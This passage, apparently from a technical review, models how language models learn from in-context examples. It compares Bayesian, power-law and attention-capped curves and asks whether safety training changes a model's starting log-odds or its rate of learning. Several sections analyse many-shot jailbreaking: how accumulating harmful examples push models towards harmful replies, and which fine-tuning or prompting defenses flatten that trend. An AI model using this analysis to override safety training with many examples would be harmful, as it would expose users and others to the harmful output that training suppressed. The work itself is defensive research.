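On synthetic text, the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues did best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but it had no such advantage on whole curves, including those from real models. The errors below are typical values, given as a share of the average probability.

| Law | Adjustable numbers for five tasks | Synthetic text, whole curve | Synthetic text, predicted from the first 5% | Seven real models, whole curve |
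| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian | 16 | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power | 15 | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Logistic | 20 | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Bounded power | 20 | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |

The Bayesian law still had an advantage in prediction when the researchers trained the networks for equal numbers of steps instead of with equal computing power. The fitted values also made sense, since the starting weights were roughly equal, as in the training data, and the efficiency factor E tended to be higher when each example was longer and so contained more information.

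However, much of the advantage comes from a simplification. The original law has a separate probability for every pair of tasks, so it needs 31 adjustable numbers for five tasks. It fitted whole curves well but predicted worst of all, with an error of 18.2%. Arora and colleagues reduced the 31 numbers to 16 by assuming that some of the probabilities were equal. Setting probabilities equal in a different way, with just as few numbers, gave an error of 6.0%, hardly better than the power law. Bayes' rule alone therefore doesn't explain the good predictions.

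The seven real models were chat versions of Gemma and Llama with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers filled the context window with examples from reasoning tests, persona questions and a set of harmful requests, then discarded the last tenth because many models deteriorated there. Errors depended much more on the model than on the law, at about 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29% for Gemma 2B under every law. Most differences between laws were not statistically significant, but the logistic law did significantly better than the Bayesian one.

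These errors measure differences in probability, not in NLL, so they provide little information about long prompts on which a model is already near its ceiling. The laws' predictions about the value of another example differ most on those prompts. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't prove that language models are Bayesian learners, because other laws fit equally well.

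The choice of curve also affects what researchers conclude about larger models. Anil and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each model size and found larger exponents for larger models, which they interpret as faster learning from examples. For two other tasks, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions, they got a good fit from a formula that keeps s the same at every size and changes only the floor. Under that formula, larger models start ahead but learn no faster. The formula did not fit the psychopathy questions.

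### Bayesian learning with diminishing returns

A power law is compatible with Bayesian updating. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely at first. After n heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss lands heads, so the log-odds are ln(n + 1). The log-odds are 2.3 after 9 heads and 4.6 after 99. The tosses are independent given the coin's bias and the updating is exact, yet each head raises the log-odds by less than the one before.

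If a coin must land heads either 60% or 40% of the time, each head adds 0.405 to the log-odds between those two possibilities. But the learner is considering every possible bias, so there is always another value slightly closer to 100%, and ruling out the values below it takes more and more tosses.

Starting preferences are also harder to overcome in this case. Suppose a learner begins as if it had counted 1 head and 999 tails. Its probability of heads starts at 0.1% and becomes (n + 1)/(n + 1,000) after n heads, so it needs 998 heads to reach 50%. A learner with the same starting probability but only two sharply different hypotheses could switch after a few heads.

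Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found both kinds of learner in small transformers. In one experiment, they trained networks on sequences of coloured balls drawn from a fixed collection of urns, each with its own mix of colours. A network could predict the next ball by working out which urn the sequence came from, or by counting the colours so far and adding a small starting count for each. Networks trained on few urns behaved as if they were recognising the urn, while those trained on many behaved as if they were counting. With an intermediate number of urns, networks began close to counting and moved towards recognising urns as training continued.

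This suggests that different behaviours in one language model could follow different curves. A famous person who appears in thousands of documents may resemble a known urn, which a few draws can identify. Swapped labels may be more like an unfamiliar urn, because the model has to estimate how consistently the new rule applies. That would fit the finding that Llama adopts the Hitler persona after about six facts but learns swapped labels slowly or incompletely, though the experiments on those behaviours didn't test this explanation.

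Bayes' rule also limits how slowly a learner can adapt to the examples. Suppose one hypothesis has a starting probability w and always gives the answer in the examples. The learner must then give any run of those answers a probability of at least w. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive answers, so the answers' NLLs can't add up to more than ln(1/w). For w = 0.001, the limit is 6.9.

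The belief-dynamics formula exceeds this limit. With b = −6.9, g = 1 and d = 0.5, the first answer alone has an NLL of 6.9, which reaches the limit, and the first 48 answers total about 120. A Bayesian learner with only the formula's two hypotheses would have adopted the persona almost immediately. Either the model uses many more hypotheses or something reduces the weight of its examples.

### Why examples might lose force

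Redundancy is the simplest explanation. A hundred questions about one character trait may contain much less information than a hundred independent observations. If the evidence from any two examples has a correlation of 0.05, a standard formula from survey statistics makes n examples equivalent to n/(1 + 0.05 × (n − 1)) independent ones. Twenty examples are then equivalent to about 10 and a hundred to about 17, and the total stays below 20 however many are added.

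Forgetting can produce a similar curve. If each new example reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, the total again never exceeds the value of 20 fresh examples. In both cases the evidence levels off, whereas N^(1−d) keeps growing. To match the belief-dynamics formula, each example would have to lose weight more slowly as it ages, so that an example n places back keeps a weight proportional to n^(−d).

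The total curve can't show whether redundancy or fading with distance is responsible, but an experimenter could separate them by changing the prompt. Putting neutral text between the examples and the final question should weaken the examples if their influence fades with distance, but it shouldn't make them more redundant. Varying the subjects of the examples should reduce redundancy without affecting how fast their influence fades.

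The way attention works is another reason. An attention component takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, with weights that add up to one, so it can't give a hundred examples a hundred times the weight of one. Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which one component carries information from the examples to the final question. That component gives every example equal weight and the rest to a token at the start of the prompt. With n examples, the start token's share is c/(n + c), where c depends on how strongly the component favours that token.

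If all the examples are identical, the gap between the component's output and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which gives a power law with s = 1. If the examples vary, each one contributes something they all share, such as "name the colour", and something of its own, such as "say red". The individual parts average out in proportion to 1/√n, so s = 1/2. Either way, the output approaches a limit, and the behaviour flips only if that limit favours the new behaviour strongly enough.

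Arora and colleagues object that this model can't be the real mechanism, because it predicts an unbounded power law, and curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. The objection isn't decisive, because the bounded law's error on the seven real models was only 0.4 percentage points lower. The share c/(n + c) is also finite when there are no examples, so the power law's infinite value there comes from a simplification later in the derivation. Anil and colleagues left testing for such a mechanism in real models to future work.

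A penalty on complex hypotheses is a less convincing explanation for why each further example adds less evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues explain their networks' behaviour as a compromise between accuracy and simplicity, in which a network adopts a complex strategy only when it improves predictions enough to justify the complexity. A fixed penalty would lower the starting log-odds, as in Kowalyshyn and colleagues' grid and ring experiment, but would not change how much evidence later examples add. It could weaken later examples only if it grew as examples accumulated.

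Bigelow and colleagues take their discount from Wurgaft and colleagues, who used it to describe how evidence grows with the amount of training data. In that setting, the power law reflects how training gradually reduces a network's error by changing its weights. Examples in a prompt don't change the weights, so using the same formula for them needs a separate justification.

### Constant evidence that looks discounted

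Later examples may add as much evidence as earlier ones. The apparent decline could come from averaging over questions whose answers shift at different rates as examples are added.

Suppose the error on each question falls as e^(−rn), where n is the number of examples and r is the question's own rate. Once the error is small, each further example adds the same amount, r, to the log-odds of a correct answer. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error is almost exactly 1/n, or 10% after 10 examples and 1% after 100. A question with a rate of 0.5 has an error of 0.7% after 10 examples and practically none after 100. The average follows a power law because the slowest questions account for a growing share of the remaining error.

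Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a result of this kind for repeated sampling, in which a model tries the same problem many times and succeeds if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of k.

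The proof shows that the difference depends on the hardest problems. If the density of problems near p = 0, where the model almost never succeeds, is proportional to p^(s−1), the average follows a power law with exponent s. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law in the average implies that the difficulties have this heavy-tailed distribution.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 requests that models are supposed to refuse. The curve for each problem or request was exponential, even when the average followed a power law. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no heavy tail, and its average improved faster than any power law.

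The proof applies to examples in a prompt only by analogy. Separate attempts at a problem are independent by design, but the examples in a prompt all act on the same answer. The questions also differ in their starting log-odds, not just their rates. Still, averaging is a serious alternative to a real discount, because Anil and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues both fitted averages. Fitting a curve to each question separately would help settle the matter. If averaging is the whole explanation, the log-odds for a single question should rise linearly with the number of examples.

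### Direct tests of updating

Checking whether a model's successive predictions are consistent with one another tests Bayesian updating more directly than curve fitting does. Falck and colleagues did this using the martingale property, which requires that data the model generates for itself should not, on average, change its predictions.

The coin of unknown bias shows why. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, a Bayesian learner who began with all biases equally likely gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Suppose the learner makes up a fifth toss from its own prediction. If that toss is heads, the probability rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the probability falls to 4/7. Weighted by the 2/3 chance of heads and the 1/3 chance of tails, the average is still 2/3. A model whose average prediction changes behaves as if it had learned something from data it invented, which Falck and colleagues call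 an introspective hallucination.

The researchers illustrate the practical problem with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company asked a language model to fill in the remaining results, the forecast could depend on which patient the model filled in first, even though the order of patients is irrelevant. Bayesian updating satisfies the martingale property when order is irrelevant, so the violations they found mean that the models were not doing Bayesian updating.

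Falck and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty falls at the right rate. After many tosses, a Bayesian learner's uncertainty about a coin's bias roughly halves each time the number of tosses quadruples. Models deviated from this pattern too, and the researchers conclude that learning from examples is not Bayesian. This is compatible with the more favourable conclusion from Arora and colleagues, because a learner can follow a Bayesian curve closely on average and still make predictions that are inconsistent in detail.

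Neither test shows how the models depart from Bayes' rule. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the models discounted old tosses, which suggests forgetting, at least for coins.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured how models update on real scientific evidence. They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a cancer cell line. They then showed the models up to 16 related experimental findings, asking for the probability of the hypothesis before the first finding and at each later stage. The change in log-odds from one stage to the next is the weight the model gave to the new finding, and the sum of these changes is the cumulative weight of evidence.

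After 16 findings, Qwen3-30B answering without reasoning had moved towards the truth by an average of 1.0 in log-odds, and Claude Opus 5 by 0.3. Shifts of this size would raise the probability of a true hypothesis from 50% to 73% and 58%, respectively. These totals alone don't show whether later findings had less effect, because the findings varied in relevance and some pointed away from the truth.

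Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Without reasoning, Qwen3's updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also updated too much. Random variation in the models' stated probabilities somewhat exaggerates the excess. The researchers then trained a version of Qwen3 with a reward for accurate probabilities. Its updates were close to the right size, so training can change how much weight a model gives to evidence.

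They also tested additivity by pairing a supporting finding with a matching one that refuted the hypothesis. The pair's effect should equal the sum of the two separate effects. For the original Qwen3 without reasoning, the discrepancy was 1.7 in log-odds. Training the model to give accurate probabilities reduced this to below 0.23. But a model can forecast well without adding up evidence correctly. Another trained version, which produced a probability directly instead of writing it out, made the most accurate forecasts of all and still had a discrepancy of nearly 1.

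Order also mattered in the biological task, where earlier findings had more influence. Letting the model reason first reduced this bias. In the coin and letter experiments, recent evidence had more influence. Forgetting would favour recent evidence, so it can't explain the pattern in the biological task. Because the effect of order differed between tasks, a discount measured on one kind of evidence may not apply to another.

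## Does safety training change the starting point or the rate of learning from examples?

Safety training usually aims to make harmful behaviour rare, not to change how a model weighs evidence, unlike the training that corrected the size of Qwen3's updates. If safety training only lowers the starting log-odds b, enough examples can still bring the behaviour back. Training that also cuts the evidence rate g to zero, or limits the total evidence from examples, could prevent the behaviour from returning.

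The flip-count formula gives the size of the difference. The table starts from a behaviour with odds of 1 to 1,000 and an evidence rate of 1.

| Effect of training | Flip count at d = 0 | Flip count at d = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 | 48 |
| The behaviour becomes a million times rarer | 21 | 429 |
| Each example adds a tenth as much evidence | 69 | 4,772 |
| Total evidence cannot exceed 5 | No flip | No flip |

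In the last row, the log-odds stop at −1.9, a probability of 13%. Unless the evidence rate is zero, lowering it only delays the flip, but the flip may then require a longer prompt than the model can accept.

A flip count alone can't show which of these changes has happened, so researchers have to compare whole curves from before and after training.

### Fitted priors before and after training

In the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues, the starting weights w₊ and w₋ represent a model's prior, while p₊, the probability of a task's own examples under that task, represents the model's knowledge of the task. Changing p₊ changes both the evidence from each example, E × ln(p₊/p₋), and the ceiling on the answer's probability. If p₊ is 0.9, p₋ is 0.3 and E is 1, each example adds 1.1 to the evidence. If training cuts p₊ to 0.6, each example adds 0.7 and the ceiling drops to 60%.

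The researchers fine-tuned their small transformers, which had learned five kinds of artificial text, on only one kind. They varied the amount of fine-tuning from 1% to 100% of the pretraining data and refitted the law at each stage. Light fine-tuning moved the prior strongly towards the favoured text and left knowledge of the other four kinds mostly intact. The prior moved abruptly once fine-tuning passed a certain amount, which was higher for larger networks. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged knowledge of the other texts, so even in this simple setting training didn't act only on the prior.

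They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO reduced the networks' knowledge of all five kinds of text, including the favoured kind. This can happen because DPO rewards only the difference between the two probabilities, which can grow while both fall. The law's typical error also rose, from under 3% before fine-tuning to 7% after supervised fine-tuning and 8.5% after DPO, so the fitted parameters are least reliable for the networks trained with DPO.

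Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which was only pretrained, with the Instruct version, which was also post-trained. The Instruct version had lower priors for answering harmful requests and for three malign personas. But with enough examples, the fitted probability of the unsafe task still approached its maximum in both versions. They conclude that post-training made the behaviours less likely initially but no harder to learn from examples. They suggest that post-training may use too little computing power, compared with pretraining, to do more than lower the priors.

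This result counts against a low limit on total evidence, but not against a lower evidence rate. A model that gained half as much evidence from each example would need twice as many examples to reach the same level. The synthetic experiments also leave the rate uncertain, because the published comparison of knowledge is of p₊, which sets the ceiling. The rate also depends on p₋, which can't be read directly from the curve, and Arora and colleagues warn that fitted estimates of such hidden values can easily be wrong.

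### A higher intercept and the same slope

Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful replies during training, using Anthropic models from the time of Claude 2.0. They plotted it against the number of examples, with both axes logarithmic. The intercept of each line reflects how unlikely a harmful reply is with very few examples, and the slope reflects how quickly more examples make it likelier. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept and left the slope largely unchanged.

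The researchers then trained models to resist these prompts by rewarding or demonstrating harmless answers to prompts that contained up to ten harmful examples. The intercept rose again, but the slope again stayed about the same, as did the floor of the curve, K. In tests with harmless examples, the slope fell to zero because the models already gave harmless answers and had nothing left to learn from the examples.

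A higher intercept can still produce a long delay. On a power law with no floor, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed to reach a given NLL by 2^(1/s), which is 4 when s is 0.5 and 16 when s is 0.25. Anil and colleagues accept that this may be enough for a model with a limited context window. But anything else in the prompt that lowers the intercept shortens the delay just as quickly, so they argue that a lasting solution has to flatten the slope or raise the floor. They leave open whether different training could do this.

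There is a theoretical reason to expect a change in the starting point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly rewards preferred answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, give the standard solution to this problem, which in log-odds becomes:

new log-odds = old log-odds + β × difference in reward

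The constant β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a harmful answer earns 2 points less than a refusal, whatever comes before it in the prompt, and β is 5. Training then subtracts 10 from the log-odds of the harmful answer at every number of examples, which changes only b. To cancel evidence that grows with the number of examples, the difference in reward would have to grow too. However, the formula describes only an ideally trained model on prompts that the training covers. It doesn't determine how a network trained on prompts with ten examples will respond to prompts with a hundred.

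### What an unchanged slope implies

Whether an unchanged slope implies that training alters only the prior depends on which part of the curve the experiment covers.

A change in the starting point can look like a change in the rate of learning. Suppose training lowers the starting odds of a Yes-or-No behaviour with g = 1 and d = 0.5 from 1:1,000 to 1:1,000,000. Going from 4 examples to 16 provides the same evidence before and after training, adding 2 to the log-odds. But the NLL falls by 40% before training (from 4.9 to 3.0) and by only 17% after it (from 11.8 to 9.8), so the slope on logarithmic axes changes from −0.37 to −0.13.

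The reverse mistake is also possible. If training doubled the NLL at both points, to 9.8 and 5.9, the two lines would be parallel even though both the starting distance and the evidence rate had doubled. The 12 extra examples would add nearly 4 to the log-odds instead of 2.

When the behaviour is very likely, parallel lines do mean that only the starting point has changed. The NLL is then almost equal to the probability of the other answer, so doubling it subtracts 0.69 from the log-odds at every number of examples. But safety researchers mostly care about the earlier part of the curve, where the behaviour is still unlikely.

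Written replies complicate the matter further, because their exact wording remains improbable even if the model is certain to be insulting. Suppose the wording accounts for 100 units of NLL and the starting odds of any insult are 1 to 1,000. The total is then 107, and making an insult certain lowers it by less than 7%. In Anil and colleagues' training experiments, the average NLL of insulting replies was between about 100 and 160. Examples can also lower the NLL by making the wording more predictable, without making the model more likely to insult.

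When researchers fit a curve to a short range of example counts, different combinations of intercept, slope and floor can also give similar fits. Anil and colleagues tested their targeted training with at most about 30 examples, and over that range a steep curve with a high floor can look much like a shallow curve with a low one. Their results are good evidence that training didn't stop examples from having an effect, but weaker evidence that each example still added the same amount to the log-odds.

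A cleaner experiment would use questions with two possible answers, plot the log-odds directly, and repeat the test at several points during training. If training changed only the starting point, the curves would stay the same vertical distance apart however many examples the prompt contained. If training lowered the evidence rate, the gap would widen as examples were added.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

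Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did find a change in slope. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained 8 to 65 examples of harmful or insulting answers, followed by an appropriate final answer. Others were ordinary conversations. A few asked the model to continue a sequence of numbers, which was meant to preserve its ability to learn from examples.

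The slopes in the table show how much the log NLL of inappropriate replies changes each time the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means that more examples make these replies more likely. In both columns, a filter had removed some formatting from the prompt, which by itself made the slope less steep for the harmful questions.

| Examples in the test | Slope before fine-tuning | Slope after fine-tuning |
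| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful questions from a source used in training | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions from a second source | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| Harmful questions from a third source | −0.007 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 |

The slope disappeared in three of the four tests, including both sources absent from training. Without the filter, a language model judge rated 100% of the fine-tuned model's replies appropriate after 48 examples of insults, compared with 4% of the original model's.

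On the first set of harmful questions, the judge rated 5% of the original model's replies inappropriate with no examples and 44% with 48 examples, an increase of 2.7 in log-odds. The fine-tuned model's rate was 2% in both cases. If fine-tuning had changed only the starting point, the same increase in log-odds would have raised that rate to about 23%. This check is rough, because each rate comes from only 100 questions, and one or two misjudged replies could account for the 2%. If the true starting rate were nearer 0.1%, a lower starting point could explain the result even if the examples had lost none of their effect, though the vanished slopes make that less likely.

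Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the variety of formatting in their training prompts, without which the improvement did not generalise. Their tests also stayed within the range covered in training, going up to 48 examples, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start giving harmful answers to the first set of questions at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000, so someone could test the projection.

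Under Bayes' rule, an example is evidence about the assistant only if the assistant's character affects how likely the example is to appear. Training could therefore weaken the effect of examples by leading the model to treat the example answers as text that a user wrote. Their log-likelihood ratio would then be near zero, because the user could have written them for any assistant. One of Ackerman and Panickssery's side experiments fits this explanation. They also trained the model to predict the bad answers inside the user's text, hoping it would better distinguish the user's words from its own. This flattened the slopes very effectively, but they abandoned it because the model might have learned the bad behaviour.

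They also tried activation steering, which shifts the starting point in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. Every version either had too little effect on harmful replies or interfered with the model's ordinary use of its prompt.

The fine-tuned model kept most of its abilities. It learned a new task, labelling strings of ones and zeros, from up to 64 examples as well as the original did, but this didn't test whether examples could still override a harmless preference. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.85 before fine-tuning, a difference within the margin of error. But its style changed, and when two judges compared replies in ordinary conversations, both preferred the original model's more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's.

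### Do chat models learn less from examples?

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish between using examples to bring out an ability the model already has, such as translation, and using them to make the model replace its usual expectations with new information, such as one person's opinions. They call the second use in-context steerability. They compared base and chat versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. On tasks requiring steerability, the chat version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On tasks requiring existing abilities, it was worse in only two of 24.

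Post-training often hurt the models' probability estimates more than their accuracy. When Gemma had to predict a person's answers to a survey of values from that person's earlier answers, the base version was right 42.1% of the time and the chat version 40.4%. But the average NLL rose from 1.5 to 4.1, which means the typical probability given to the person's actual answer fell from 22% to 2%. Post-training had made the model much more confident in its wrong guesses. That could be because its starting log-odds were further from zero, because it gave the examples less weight, or both. The published averages can't separate these explanations because they combine prompts of different lengths.

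An older result suggests that the starting point and the rate can move in opposite directions. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made models better at learning meaningless labels from examples but worse at following swapped labels. Meaningless labels don't conflict with training, so the improvement on them suggests a higher evidence rate. The models may have learned faster from examples but still needed more of them to follow swapped labels, because their starting preferences had become even stronger.

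The effect also varies between models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested statements in the prompt that contradicted what a model had learned. Base models generally followed them at least as often as chat models did, but the chat version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1% more than its base version.

Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly every new question. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. The instructions may still have had as much effect as before. An instruction that adds 5 to the log-odds of answering from the other side will fail if training has lowered them by 10.

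The models also became unable to identify which answer expressed the opposing view. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 a little training on that recognition task alone. Both recognition and the ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the model mostly kept its trained default. The default and the response to context therefore seem partly separable. But the researchers measured the default by which answer was more probable, so the log-odds of the opposing answer could have risen from −10 to −2 without affecting that measure.

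Training can also increase the influence of examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training on examples in which arbitrary symbols replace the usual labels, so a model can't rely on the labels' normal meanings. Instruction tuning had reduced models' ability to follow swapped labels, and symbol tuning restored it, although average performance was still not significantly better than guessing. Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on many sets of examples from varied sources, including individual people's opinions. On multiple-choice tasks kept out of training, these models had a lower negative log-likelihood than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons.

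*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) trains models on the choices of a program that uses Bayes' rule to infer what a user prefers. After training, the researchers could read beliefs about the user from the models' internal activity far better than before. They tested this on only one highly structured recommendation task.

### Changing the curve without changing the weights

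The experiments that measured slopes during safety training used models from 2023 and 2024. Several later studies vary the prompt or the amount of reasoning without changing the weights. They mostly report how often a behaviour occurs, which shows whether a curve has moved but not whether the starting point or the rate of learning from examples changed.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that as harmful examples accumulated, the model's internal representation of a request moved further from the region associated with refusal. Adding one example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt substantially reduced harmful replies. If the examples were added up with equal weight, the safe one would cancel only one harmful one, so it must have counted for far more, perhaps because it came last or because the model treated it as an instruction.

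Anil and colleagues had less success with safe examples at the beginning. With 205 harmful examples, the safe examples reduced harmful replies only from 61% to 54%, a change of 0.3 in log-odds. Written warnings before and after the prompt reduced them from 61% to 2%, a change of 4.3.

A longer prompt can move the starting point, b, even when the added text provides no evidence about how to behave. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of other material, including random tokens and irrelevant text, to tasks for AI agents. Some models then refused harmful tasks more often, and others less often at the same lengths. A model's b may therefore differ between short and long prompts, and someone plotting a curve from 5 examples to 500 could mistake an effect of length for an effect of the examples.

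Reasoning before answering changes the curve differently. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study of OpenAI's reasoning models, held the number of examples fixed and varied the computing power used for reasoning. The share of answers that followed the examples tended towards zero as reasoning increased. On one task, a test of whether the model obeyed a set of rules, the share first rose and then fell. Extra reasoning can't simply have lowered the starting log-odds there, because that would have reduced the share from the beginning. A little reasoning may have helped the model work out the pattern in the examples, and more may have helped it recognise that the rules forbade following that pattern.

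## Does a transformer keep a running total, or recompute it from the text?

A monkey watching moving dots has to keep a running total of the evidence, because it can't look again at dots that have disappeared. A transformer's prompt still contains every example, so the network could instead add up the evidence from scratch for each question. The two methods should give different results when an experimenter hides some of the examples from the final question, or installs a belief that no examples support.

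### Attention takes an average

A transformer keeps a state for each token, a long list of numbers that it revises at each layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, but each head outputs a weighted average, and a total requires a sum. The softmax function computes the weights by raising e to the power of each token's score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Consider an idealised head like the one in Anil and colleagues' simplified network, which gives every example the same weight. If R tokens of other text, such as instructions, have that weight too, N example tokens get a share of N/(N + R). If R is 100, the share is 9% at 10 example tokens, 50% at 100 and 91% at 1,000. Let V be the amount the examples would add to the log-odds if they had all the attention. Then:

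log-odds = b + V × N/(N + R)

The evidence can never exceed V. If V is 10, a behaviour that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 flips after about 223 example tokens, but one that starts at 1 to 1,000,000 never flips. Real networks are more complicated than this, and the arithmetic only illustrates how a strong enough disposition could persist through any number of examples.

On short prompts, a capped curve can look much like one that keeps growing. The table compares the belief-dynamics formula (g = 1, d = 0.5) with a capped curve in which V = 10.9 and the other text has as much weight as 28 examples.

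| Examples | Evidence under belief dynamics | Evidence under the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 48 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 10.6 |

Under both curves, a behaviour with starting odds of 1 to 1,000 flips at about 48 examples. At 128 examples, the most that Bigelow and colleagues used, its probability is 99% under belief dynamics and 88% under the cap. The curves differ much more for a behaviour that starts out a thousand times rarer, which flips at 191 examples under belief dynamics and never under the cap.

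### Ways around the cap

A network can avoid the cap if its later layers calculate the number of examples from their share of the attention. If the share is s, the number is R × s/(1 − s). This calculation gets harder as the prompt grows. When R is 100, doubling the example tokens from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the share only from 91% to 95%, so a small error in the share becomes a large error in the count. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues analysed a mechanism of this kind in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024). They proved that the feed-forward part of the network, which processes each token's state separately, has to grow in proportion to the length of the text to tell every count apart.

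Yehudai and colleagues also describe a solution that avoids this problem. If each kind of token has its own direction in the network's states, a head that attends equally to every token returns the proportion of each kind. The network can turn these proportions into counts if it also has the length of the text. This works perfectly when the states have at least as many dimensions as there are kinds of token. If there are more kinds than dimensions, the directions overlap and the counts interfere. When they trained small transformers to count, accuracy fell at the point their theory predicted. Gemini and Gemma models counted well in text made of only two symbols, and worse as the number of different symbols grew, whatever the length of the text.

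The cap is therefore not a limit of the architecture. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, 2025) proves that transformers can check complicated conditions on token counts, including any combination of polynomial inequalities. But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Adding up evidence doesn't require an exact count, though, since a network that misjudged the total by 10% would still flip, just somewhat early or late.

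Carrying a total forward one item at a time is harder. A token's state in one layer can use only what earlier tokens computed in the layers below, so passing the total from one item to the next takes a layer each time. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) points out that a counter updated this way can count only to about the number of layers, or a fixed multiple of it. Attention avoids this limit by taking in many items at once, but the network then computes the total afresh at each position from the text so far, even if it stores the result for later use. LSTMs and state-space models do carry a state from token to token, and some recent hybrid models combine such layers with attention.

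### Which letter appeared more often?

Xue and colleagues designed their letter task so that a running total would solve it perfectly. If the target letters are E and H, the model only has to add one for each E, subtract one for each H and check the sign at the end. In the standard version, the model received 40 letters, 22 of one and 18 of the other, each in its own numbered turn. The researchers filled in the reply "WAIT" after every letter but the last, so the model always received the whole sequence. It then answered either directly or after written reasoning. The conversation up to that point was the same in both cases.

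To measure how much each letter mattered, they fitted an equation to the answers from about 200 sequences per model:

preference for E = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, and x is +1 for an E and −1 for an H. Some versions of the task also included other letters, for which x is 0. The weights w₁ to w₄₀ form the integration kernel, and they are all equal if the model counts correctly.

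Unequal weights can reverse an answer. Suppose the sequence is E, E, E, H, H and the weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The three Es contribute 0.4 and the two Hs contribute 1.4, so the model answers H although E appeared more often.

The kernels for direct answers had roughly this shape, with a small peak at the first letter, little weight in the middle and a steep rise at the end. When the models reasoned in writing first, the kernels became nearly flat. The seven models used at most 12 billion parameters per token, so larger models might weight the letters more evenly without written reasoning.

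A leaky running total could also produce the steep rise at the end. If the total kept 90% of its value at each step, a letter ten turns back would count for 35% as much as the latest one. But a constant leak can't explain the peak at the first letter, because it would make the weights fall steadily towards the start of the sequence. Xue and colleagues suggest that the peak may partly reflect the strong attention that language models generally give to the beginning of a text. They also note that a kernel can't separate how strongly a letter registers when it arrives from how much of its effect survives to the end.

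In four of the models, the researchers measured where the attention heads most responsive to the letters attended when the model answered. These heads attended mostly to the first and last letters, even after reasoning, when every letter influenced the answer about equally. That equal influence therefore didn't come from attending evenly to the whole sequence. In the transcripts the researchers examined, the model went through the letters again and wrote down intermediate counts, then attended partly to those counts when it gave its final answer.

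They think this means the network builds a total when it reasons but not when it answers directly. When answering directly, it attended most to the latest letter, whose state could have held the total so far, yet its performance was close to guessing. But they didn't search the network's internal states for a total, so one might exist that direct answers don't use. Attention weights also don't prove what caused an answer.

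### How much evidence is a belief worth?

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest that a coin is fair, but another head should change the estimate by different amounts. For a Bayesian learner who initially considers all biases equally likely, it raises the predicted chance of heads from 50% to 60% after two tosses, but only to 51% after 40. An average gives the proportion of heads without the number of tosses, so a network that only averages should be poor at telling these two cases apart.

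Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they first gave a model evidence in which a proportion π of the tosses were heads. They then added 16 new tosses, of which a proportion κ, either 25% or 75%, were heads. Across many such prompts they fitted

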